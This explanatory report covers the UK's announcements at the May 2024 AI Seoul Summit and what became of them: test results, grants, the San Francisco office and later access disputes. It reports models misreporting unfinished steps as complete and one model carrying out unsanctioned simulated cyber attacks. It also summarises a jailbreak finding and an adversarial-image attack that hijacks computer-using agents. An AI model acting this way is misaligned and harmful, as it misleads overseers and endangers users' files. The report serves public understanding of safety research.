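# UK government announcements at the AI Seoul Summit, May 2024

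## What did the UK announce around the Seoul summit?

The UK and the Republic of Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series that the UK had begun six months earlier at Bletchley Park. Governments and companies agreed several texts at the summit, and the UK government announced measures of its own around the same time. The main ones were a San Francisco office for its AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), which tests advanced AI models, and up to £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI's harms.

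### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

Most of Seoul's agenda came from the November 2023 meeting at Bletchley. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, listed that meeting's results. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the scientific literature on AI risk. Eleven countries and the leading developers also agreed to work together on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work.

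Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched AISI on the closing day, 2 November. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this made the four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose Secretary of State was Michelle Donelan. Hogarth recalled that DSIT had just one AI researcher in June 2023.

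Donelan set out the purpose of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in a paper to Parliament, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, research safety, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. AISI is not a regulator. It does not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one, and in 2024 it needed developers' consent to access unreleased models.

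The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as priorities for the second meeting, whereas Bletchley had concentrated on safety. On 21 May, Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a virtual session for leaders. Donelan and the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, chaired an in-person meeting of ministers in Seoul the next day. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has one ministerial session on safety and another on wider effects such as energy use, jobs and misinformation.

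### The announcements by date

The table separates measures the UK could adopt alone or with one partner from joint outcomes, which needed several governments or companies to agree.

| Date in 2024 | Announcement | Whose it was |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May (public since 21 April) | Inspect, free software for testing AI models | UK |
| 17 May | Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI | UK secretariat, with 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
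| 20 May | First published results of AISI's model tests | UK |
| 20 May | Plan for an AISI office in San Francisco | UK |
| 20 May | Partnership on AI safety | UK and Canada |
| 20 May | AISI technical team of over 30; Jade Leung as chief technology officer | UK |
| 21 May | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Joint: ten countries and the EU |
| 21 May | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Joint: 16 companies |
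| 22 May | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Joint: 27 countries and the EU |
| 22 May | Up to £8.5 million in research grants | UK |

Inspect, a library of code for giving tasks to a model and scoring its responses, has two release dates because the software came out before the ministerial announcement. Donelan announced its release on 10 May, in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), as the first time a state-backed body had made such a platform available to all. But the post on Inspect's release in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* is dated 21 April. The release history in CERN's *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, a copy of the software's download page at the European physics laboratory, lists version 0.3.2 on the same day. A later post by the AI Security Institute, however, puts the release in May. The institute's *Changelog* lists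 a new version as recent as 31 October 2026.

The interim scientific report was partly a UK measure and partly a joint one. The countries at Bletchley had agreed to it, and the UK, as host, commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing. AISI provided the secretariat. The report summarises existing research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries, and notes where scientists disagree. By design, it makes no policy recommendations. A final version was due before the next summit, in France.

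### The joint outcomes

In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders endorsed the summit's three priorities as shared aims. The signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union. They attached a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science, which the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* describes as an agreement to launch the first international network of AI safety institutes. As the summit opened, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US's own plan for such a network in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

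Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary and cover the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the US, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. Companies that had not already published a framework for measuring their models' risks promised to do so before the French summit.

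Ministers from 27 countries and the EU closed the summit with a statement committing them to develop proposals for shared thresholds, the points at which a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their examples were helping with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists signatories including every member of the G7, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. China had signed at Bletchley and attended in Seoul, but is not listed.

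### The first published test results

In April 2024, AISI tested five large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, that were already in public use. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* identifies the models only by colour (Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow), so readers could not tell which companies' models did well or badly. The tests covered four domains, but AISI did not run every test on every model.

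For cyber security, the testers used "capture the flag" problems, exercises in which the solver has to get past an obstacle to find a string of text in a file or on a server. There were 83 problems for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 that experts had written privately for AISI. Each model had three attempts at each problem. The most capable models solved more than half of the school problems but made little headway on the university ones. Their scores on the private set were comparable, which makes it unlikely that they were repeating answers from their training data.

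In chemistry and biology, AISI asked the models more than 600 private questions and compared their written answers with those of people who had PhDs or relevant work experience. These experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most models performed about as well as the experts. The result is striking, but the human baseline was rather thin, since only two or three experts answered the questions in three of the four subject areas. AISI acknowledged that the questions measured how well models retrieve information, and said it was still developing tests of longer scientific planning and running trials of how much a model helps a person in practice.

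The agent evaluations tested whether a model could carry out a computer task by itself, using tools for writing and running code. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a machine, would take a human software engineer under an hour, while long ones could take four to 20 hours. Two models finished between 20% and 40% of the short tasks, but no model finished a long one. On the long tasks, the models often began with a sensible plan but then failed to check their work or correct early mistakes, and some treated unfinished steps as complete.

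Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI found that fairly simple methods overcame those refusals in every model it tested in this domain. Some models gave harmful answers even to a direct request.

AISI wrote that none of this gave any assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". The agreement at Bletchley had also raised the prospect of governments testing models before their release, and tests of models already on the market did not show that this was happening. Hogarth reported that AISI had tested one frontier model before deployment, but published no findings from it in May. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* cited reporting by Politico that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the agreed access to their latest models. The same article relayed criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research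 body on AI and society, which argued that AISI had no power to stop a release and that a testing regime was "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers". AISI and its US counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December. These tests somewhat weakened the objection about access but did not address the one about legal powers.

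The May 2024 results are long out of date as a measure of AI. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* shows that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions. In 2026, its testers have watched models complete simulated multi-step cyber attacks from start to finish. In September, they reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

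### The partnership with Canada

Donelan and Canada's science minister, François-Philippe Champagne, agreed a partnership on 20 May. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) sets out its three parts: staff secondments, shared priority access to British computing, and a joint research programme on "systemic AI safety". Systemic AI safety means reducing AI's harms at the level of institutions, infrastructure and other systems that society relies on, rather than working on the model itself.

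AISI called this a partnership with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which did not yet exist. Canada had announced $50 million for AI safety in April, and the institute followed on 12 November, according to Brooks (2024) in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, written for the research organisation CIFAR. For its first six months, the agreement was a statement of intent between two ministries. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the ministers promised to specify the details once Canada had said more about its institute, and to work toward a memorandum of understanding, a written but non-binding statement of planned cooperation.

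**Secondments.** The two governments committed to making professional exchanges easier. Mitacs' *UK–Canada Partnership Creates Artificial Intelligence Safety Exchange Program* describes an earlier university scheme, from before the partnership, that offered 35 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers 12 to 24 weeks in the other country in early 2024. There appears to be no public record of a staff exchange between the two institutes.

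**Computing.** AISI's founders had promised it priority use of the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and the Dawn machine in Cambridge. Under the partnership, AISI would share its allocation with the Canadian institute for joint research. This was a real concession because large-scale computing was scarce and expensive, but evidence is lacking that Canadian staff have used the allocation. EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, also signed an agreement with the Digital Research Alliance of Canada in November 2025 to exchange knowledge about running large research machines (EPCC, 2025). That agreement is based on a separate UK-Canada memorandum on computing from January 2024, so it cannot count as a result of the Seoul package.

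**Systemic AI safety.** The ministers intended the American institute to join this programme too. Two days later, Donelan launched the British grants. The UK government's press release, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, included a comment from Champagne about Canada's record in AI governance, in which he pledged no money or staff. Applicants had to be based in the UK, although AISI encouraged them to work with researchers abroad and hoped to collaborate with other institutes.

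BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes a Canadian contribution in 2025 to AISI's Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. This research concerns the models themselves, so it falls outside systemic safety as the two governments had defined it, but the contribution is the clearest case of the institutes funding research together. In February 2026 AISI announced the fund's first 60 projects and said the fund totalled £27 million.

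The planned memorandum is harder to trace. After meeting UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer in June 2025, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a partnership agreement to strengthen the institutes' existing collaboration. The two countries signed a memorandum in December 2025, but it covered digital government and the digital economy. The Government of Canada's news release on the signing, *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025), contains only one undertaking on AI safety, that the two institutes will continue to collaborate.

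## Why did the UK plan an office in San Francisco, and did it open?

AISI probably never opened its San Francisco office, although no first-hand source confirms whether it did. It still got access to American companies' unreleased models through voluntary agreements and joint work with the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to withhold their new models from British testers, and reportedly withdrew the request about two weeks later.

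### What Donelan promised

On 20 May 2024 Donelan announced that AISI would open its first overseas office that summer. *UK Government opens AI Safety Institute in San Francisco* (Fowle, 2024) described the office as a complementary branch of the London headquarters, starting with a team of technical staff under a research director. The headline was premature, since the article reports only a plan.

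The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Announcing our San Francisco office* is two sentences long and contains no budget, address or opening date. Computer Weekly noted the lack of information about which roles AISI would be hiring for, or how many. AISI also did not name the research director. In the progress report it published that day, AISI was already advertising for engineers and scientists in London, but promised San Francisco vacancies only "soon". That left a few months at most to find premises and hire a team. AISI was also very small to be opening a second site, with a total staff of 32 according to TechCrunch.

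### The case for an office

The government wanted to recruit in the Bay Area, be close to the AI companies there, and work more closely with the US. TechCrunch found it interesting that Britain was setting up in the US when the two countries already had an agreement to work together on AI safety. Donelan gave the site the same three reasons in an interview and said that some of the companies had bases in the UK, but she did not explain what AISI could not do from London.

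TechCrunch suggested that an office would also raise Britain's profile with companies whose investment it wanted. Donelan called the expansion central to a plan for new international standards on AI safety (Landi, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*).

The most practical reason was recruitment. Many of the people AISI wanted lived in the Bay Area, and some of them would presumably have worked for the British government but not moved to London for it. AISI has still grown quickly at home. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, gives a total of about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Its September 2026 notice, *Misuse Red Team*, puts most salaries between £65,000 and £145,000 and lists former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among the technical staff. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh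 and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. AISI clearly did not need a Californian office to build a strong team, though nobody can say how many good candidates it missed by staying in Britain.

The argument for being near the companies was weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all in the Bay Area, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. AISI's problem in May 2024 was that developers could decline to hand over unreleased models, and most reportedly had. Regular contact might have built trust and made technical discussions easier, but it would not have given AISI a right to test any models.

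### What the agreement with the US already provided

Donelan and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) contains Donelan's account of it. The two governments intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including the methods and infrastructure behind them;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
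- collaborate on technical safety research;
- explore exchanges of staff between their institutes;
- share information, as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the partnership took effect immediately. But the only test the memorandum specified was on a publicly available model, so it did not promise either institute access to unreleased systems. It also referred to contracts, so if a company gave one institute access to a model in confidence, that institute could not necessarily share what it learned.

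The memorandum and the office therefore overlapped only in part. The memorandum was between two governments, so it could not help AISI hire in California and did not bind companies. But the office seems unlikely to have added much to work with American officials. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* lists closer collaboration, shared research and joint evaluations among the office's purposes, and the memorandum already covered all three. The American institute also had far less money to contribute. The think tank CFG puts its budget at $10 million for 2024/25 and the British institute's at £100 million, although the British figure is not for a single year.

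### After the July 2024 election

Labour won the general election on 4 July, and Peter Kyle replaced Donelan. On 29 August, Martin Coulter of Reuters reported that the new government was considering scrapping the San Francisco office as it looked for savings across its AI plans. AISI would have had to pay staff there market rates, estimated at more than $100,000 each.

Cost alone does not explain the idea well. Paying ten people $100,000 each would have cost $1 million a year, which is small compared with AISI's budget, though premises and higher salaries would have added to it. Coulter's source, who was close to DSIT, gave a political explanation: "Labour always needs to somehow look different to the Tories". The source said that reining in work on AI safety, with its focus on existential risks, was an easy way to do that. Coulter also reported, citing three sources, that Kyle had dismissed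 Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of AISI and the only AI researcher Hogarth had found at DSIT in June 2023.

The claim about the office came from one anonymous person and concerned an option, so it does not show that ministers went on to cancel anything. A government spokesperson gave Reuters a general statement about using AI for growth that did not address the office. The report is more useful as evidence of timing, because Coulter wrote of a "planned" office that was originally due to open over the summer, which was nearly over by then.

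In November, Kyle told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he had inherited programmes that were "not costed or funded" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Some were large programmes that prime ministers and chancellors had announced, whereas the San Francisco office was small and Donelan had announced it. Kyle named no programmes in that answer, so it does not confirm that he had dropped the office.

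### Did the office open?

There appears to be no public announcement that the office opened or that the government cancelled it. Parliament does not seem to have received an answer about what happened to it either. The remaining evidence is indirect, and nearly all of it supports the same conclusion.

The organisational news on the AI Security Institute's (AISI) website does not mention an opening between the progress report of 20 May 2024 and a conference notice on 19 September. *Our First Year*, a review published two months later by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, does not mention a new American office either, although it discusses cooperation with the US government and recruitment, to which such an office would have been relevant. In March 2026, AISI's original notice still read "We are opening an office in San Francisco!"

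The job advertisements are better evidence. In August 2025 AISI advertised on Tech Nation's job board for a research director, the rank it had chosen to lead the San Francisco team. The job required at least three days a week in the London office. When AISI advertised the director's job in June 2026, it gave the location as Greater London and mentioned no American site in its description of the organisation. Applicants for the red-team posts in September 2026 could work in London or, in some cases, in government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol.

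This does not rule out a small presence, since AISI could have stationed one or two people in California for a time without mentioning them in advertisements for jobs in Britain. But AISI would have had to advertise for a technical team with its own research director, and had good reason to publicise the team after announcing the plan so prominently. The most likely explanation is that the plan lapsed in the second half of 2024.

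### How AISI got access without it

By November 2024, according to Ilott and Leung, AISI had evaluated 16 models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it to test their most advanced ones. It had also run several joint testing exercises with the US government. This went further than the April memorandum, which had required only one joint exercise, on a public model. The two joint tests that the institutes published that November and December were on models not yet released.

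The number of models tested kept rising. In a ministerial answer from October 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan said AISI had tested more than 30 models since its launch. This figure includes tests carried out after release, so it overstates how often companies gave AISI early access. AISI also made agreements with individual companies, and by October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website featured a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

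All of this was voluntary and depended on the US government not objecting. That became less certain after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Fortune, 2025). Cooperation with the US institute had been one of the three reasons for the San Francisco office, and the new administration was less interested in AI safety.

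### The 2026 dispute over American models

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official also told Politico that the reason was that these were American companies, and described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model.

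Anthropic had already withheld a model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. It released the model only to a group of US organisations and wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. It is less clear whether OpenAI also withheld anything, because the company declined to comment.

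The administration soon reversed the block, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carries the Reuters version, treats this as a sign that Washington was softening towards international work on AI safety. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, so the first accounts of the reversal rest on the Telegraph's reporting. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's explanation that Narayan, by then the AI minister, had privately lobbied for the reversal. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, but the reports from September describe a request. The difference may have mattered little in practice, since Anthropic appears to have complied.

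An office in San Francisco would hardly have prevented any of this. AISI lost access because of a decision in Washington about the companies' nationality, and according to the Telegraph, a minister's lobbying restored access. At most, staff there might have heard about the problem sooner.

In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they expected to give it more power and independence. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI still cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Even if AISI had that power, Britain would have found it difficult to use against an American company that was doing what its own government had asked.

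## What was the £8.5 million for, and what did it pay for?

The £8.5 million was mainly for research on protecting society from AI's harms without changing the models. Such research doesn't need a developer's consent, which AISI does need to test an unreleased model. AISI awarded 20 grants worth at most £4 million in total. The government had promised the other £4.5 million for later phases, but there appears to be no record of a later phase opening.

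### What systemic AI safety means

On 22 May 2024, the UK government described systemic AI safety as an emerging field that covers reducing AI's harms to society and adapting institutions, systems and infrastructure to AI. It gave the example of research on curbing fake images by intervening on the platforms that spread them instead of the AI models that generate them.

The developer of an image generator can train it to refuse requests for a fake photograph of a bomb attack, or to leave a hidden mark in every picture. That protects people only from that one generator, and anyone determined to deceive can switch to another, including one they can download and modify. Whichever model made the picture, a social media platform can label it, show it to fewer people or stop paying the account that posted it. But platforms face problems that testing a model reveals little about: they have to recognise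 the fake, often within hours, they may earn advertising money from it, and they will sometimes suppress a genuine photograph by mistake.

The guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), used a similar case to show what was in scope. Projects could look for ways to build people's trust in legitimate content, even while AI output remained unreliable, but training a model to give more factual answers was out of scope. The guidance covered ten sectors, including education, finance, emergency services and food supply, and asked applicants to consider how AI might develop over the next two to five years. It also suggested work that cut across sectors, such as helping insurers price AI risks.

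The AI Safety Institute (AISI) wanted this research because a model's risks depend partly on where people use it. Until then it had concentrated on how someone could misuse a model or how a model could cause accidental harm. *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) says the risks of AI models also come from "the systems and infrastructure in which they operate". A wrong answer about a drug dose, for instance, does much more damage if a hospital acts on it automatically than if a doctor checks it first. In October 2024 AISI explained how the two kinds of work fit together in cyber security. Model tests show whether a model can help with an attack, while systemic research examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to that attack and how to make it less so.

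The AI Security Institute later went further in *Navigating the uncharted*, which argues that the greatest risks from new technologies usually come from how people deploy and adopt them rather than from the technology itself. This seems too broad for some of the risks the institute tests for, since a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be dangerous almost anywhere it was available.

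### Donelan's "Phase 2"

Donelan presented the grants as "Phase 2" of a plan. She said that "with evaluation systems for AI models now in place", this phase had to be about making AI safe across the whole of society.

AISI had testing software and a first set of results by then, but it regarded evaluation as a new science and had warned that week that its results could not show that a model was safe. The research agenda it published a year later still included the "science of evaluations", according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, cites evidence from AISI's later work that some models' abilities had exceeded their evaluators' expertise.

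Donelan's argument did not depend on the premise. If model tests are incomplete and developers can decline them, society has more reason to prepare for harms that the tests miss.

### How AISI chose the projects

Shahar Avin and Christopher Summerfield led the programme at AISI. Avin was on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Summerfield was one of AISI's research directors. The partners were UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. UK-based researchers in any field could apply, and AISI planned to invite bids for larger projects later.

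AISI originally called these "fast grants", but a general election intervened and the call opened on 15 October 2024, almost five months after the announcement. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* presents the scheme as Donelan's, with the new Labour government adding the ambitions and timetable. Kyle gave it a different emphasis, describing public trust as a condition for adopting AI faster. The Turing, which later won one of the grants, was no longer listed as a delivery partner. The list now contained only two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK.

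*Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the AI Safety Institute's FAQ for applicants, sets out the rules. Up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. Researchers would own what they produced but had to make every reasonable effort to share it, and to release any software under an open-source licence. The institute expected so many applications that it reserved the right to shortlist partly at random.

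More than 300 applications arrived. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers reduced them to 82, which went to an expert panel chaired by Siân John of the cyber security company NCC Group. AISI chose the final 20, so fewer than one applicant in 15 succeeded.

### What happened to the other £4.5 million

The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4 million, for around 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. The total may be lower, since £4 million would fund 20 projects at the maximum. That left at least £4.5 million of the £8.5 million, which the government said would become available "in due course as further phases are launched".

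The second phase was central to the design. AISI told applicants that one of its main measures of success for the first phase would be whether it found promising directions for larger grants in the second, and that details would follow "at a later date". In spring 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Grants* reported that the application window had closed and the 20 projects were under way, but did not mention another phase. Lack of demand is an unlikely explanation, since 62 shortlisted applications had gone without funding and £4.5 million would have paid for 22 more grants of the maximum size.

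AISI opened another scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives its value as £5 million.

| | Systemic Safety Grants, first phase | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 15 October 2024 | 5 March 2025 |
| Total | £4 million | £5 million |
| Per project | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Who could apply | Universities, businesses and other organisations, led from the UK | Universities and non-profit organisations, in the UK or abroad |
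| Subject | Society's systems and infrastructure | AISI's research priorities, on both models and society |

The Challenge Fund probably replaced the second phase. It opened less than three weeks after AISI changed its name, and AISI has since directed researchers who study AI's risks to society to apply there. The two amounts are also close, although no public document seems to connect the budgets. But the fund was a poor match for what AISI had promised in 2024. It offered no larger grants to extend the first 20 projects, it excluded businesses, and systemic research had to compete with research on the models.

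A later phase is still possible, since the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* mentions plans for further academic grant programmes. The Alignment Project has £27 million for research on the models, some of it from partners including Canada. That is nearly seven times the most the systemic grants could have cost.

### What the projects did

**Disinformation after attacks.** Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Turing won a grant to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. In February 2026 the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published a report on the same subject. The report is very probably the grant's main product, since Stockwell worked on both, though the press coverage does not mention the grant. The researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts and ran a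 simulated security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They identified at least 15 crises since July 2024 in which AI had helped create or spread false or inflammatory material.

One was the unrest that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024. A website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. According to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*, the report found that the site's owners had set it up through a service that offered AI-written content to people seeking "passive income". In *Riot Starter*, Stockwell (2026) describes how someone generates such material, websites and automated accounts spread it, and chatbots then repeat it to people who ask what is happening. After a car drove into the crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, 40% of the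 speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, which were apparently trying to earn money from engagement.

The report's main remedies address how such material spreads and how chatbots repeat it, rather than the image generators. It recommends that Ofcom, the communications regulator, examine the advertising money behind false stories, and that chatbots display a warning when someone asks about an unfolding event. It also calls on the government to set thresholds for when an AI-driven rumour needs an official response. This is close to the aim of the May 2024 announcement. The report has better evidence on how AI contributes to crises than on how much it contributes. Its count of 15 crises shows that AI was present, but not that events would have gone differently without it. Stockwell also cites a parliamentary inquiry that blamed the Southport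 rumours on a lack of official information about the suspect.

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford studied the safety of AI agents that control a computer for their user. Bibi and Torr co-wrote *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges a "UK AISI Fast Grant". *MIP against Agent* shows how an attacker could take over such an agent with a picture.

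These agents work from screenshots. Software marks the buttons and text on the screen, then a model reads the marked screenshot and writes commands for the computer to carry out. The attacker first chooses some harmful commands, such as sending private files to a stranger. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the pixels in one patch of the screen to make the model more likely to write exactly those commands. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the attacker's text. The algorithm can change each pixel only up to a fixed limit, so that people do not notice, and the changes must not disturb the marking of buttons and text.

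The patches worked on requests and screen layouts that the researchers had not used when making them, and on more than one agent. An attacker could hide one in a desktop background or a social media post. If the harmful commands included sharing the post, the attack could spread from one computer to the next. But the method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which companies with closed models do not release. The paper appeared in March 2025, a month after the grants were due to start, so the researchers probably did much of the work before the funding began.

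This project was a less obvious fit for the programme, because part of the weakness is in the model. It fits if one sees the danger as coming from the combination of a model, control of a computer and a feed full of strangers' pictures. Another Oxford project, on how AI should make hard choices, is more difficult to reconcile with AISI's boundary, because AISI described work in this area as improving "AI decision theory", which sounds like changing the AI itself.

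**Learning from accidents.** Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham received a grant to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. The project builds on his earlier paper, *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, about what AI governance could learn from air crash investigators. One of the paper's examples is a biased diagnostic system that harms the care of many patients, a pattern that a single hospital might not recognise. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Britain has no effective system for reporting AI incidents.

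Shoaib Ehsan (Southampton), Jack Stilgoe (University College London) and Michael Milford (Queensland University of Technology) studied models that can work out where someone took a picture. They aimed to assess the risk to privacy and find technical and social ways to reduce it.

Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen at Edinburgh proposed placing AI agents in competitive and cooperative games. AISI wanted to know whether agents might start to compete or collude without their designers intending it, which would matter in a market where several companies let agents set their prices.

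Results from these last three projects are harder to find, and AISI does not appear to have published an overall account of what the 20 projects achieved. The grants were for 12 months, so the research should have ended during 2026, though papers often come out later.

### The change of name

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) then told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, in a letter that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Other parts of his department would deal with those, partly through a scheme that funds work on bias and discrimination. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also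 set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse.

In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune that AISI was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" and no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the narrower approach risked leaving many harms unaddressed, including some the government had promised to tackle through AISI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes a related complaint, that the change removed civil society's concerns from AISI's scope. Ministers could make this change easily because they had created the institute without legislation.

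The critics were right about bias. In October 2024 AISI offered to fund projects on AI reinforcing societal biases in the emergency services, and on bias in transport systems. Only four months later, Kyle ruled out bias as a focus. That is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that little had changed. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) maintained that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Hogarth said much the same.

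Meyer's broader claims are less well supported. Kyle warned in his statement that risks might come "from the models themselves", so he had not dismissed the risk of losing control of AI. The 20 grants also went ahead, with projects on privacy, workplaces and disinformation. This is weak evidence of continued interest in these subjects, because AISI had planned to choose the winners in January, before the announcement. Given that timing, the new name probably does not explain why none of the 20 project titles mentions bias or discrimination.

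AISI later started work on societal resilience and AI's influence on human opinions. Both subjects were in its May 2025 research agenda and were still among its research areas in 2026. Its Societal Resilience team now studies four main problems: excessive reliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. In June 2026, AISI published a test of whether AI systems say they are AI when people ask.

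The team has even returned to the idea of tackling fake images where they spread. The AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* to develop ways for hosting sites, app stores and operating systems to block tools that generate sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. But AI's effect on public information, the subject of the original example, is not one of the team's four priorities. Sharing such sexual images is already a crime, whereas deciding which political images a platform should restrict soon leads to arguments about freedom of speech.

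## How did ministers claim leadership, and did the claim hold?

Ministers were right that Britain had started the AI summits and launched the first AI safety institute (AISI), and other governments followed its example. Their claim that Britain led the world in making AI safe was weaker, because AISI could test only the models that companies chose to share. Sunak's government lost office six weeks after the Seoul summit. Labour kept AISI but has not passed the AI law it promised.

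### What ministers said

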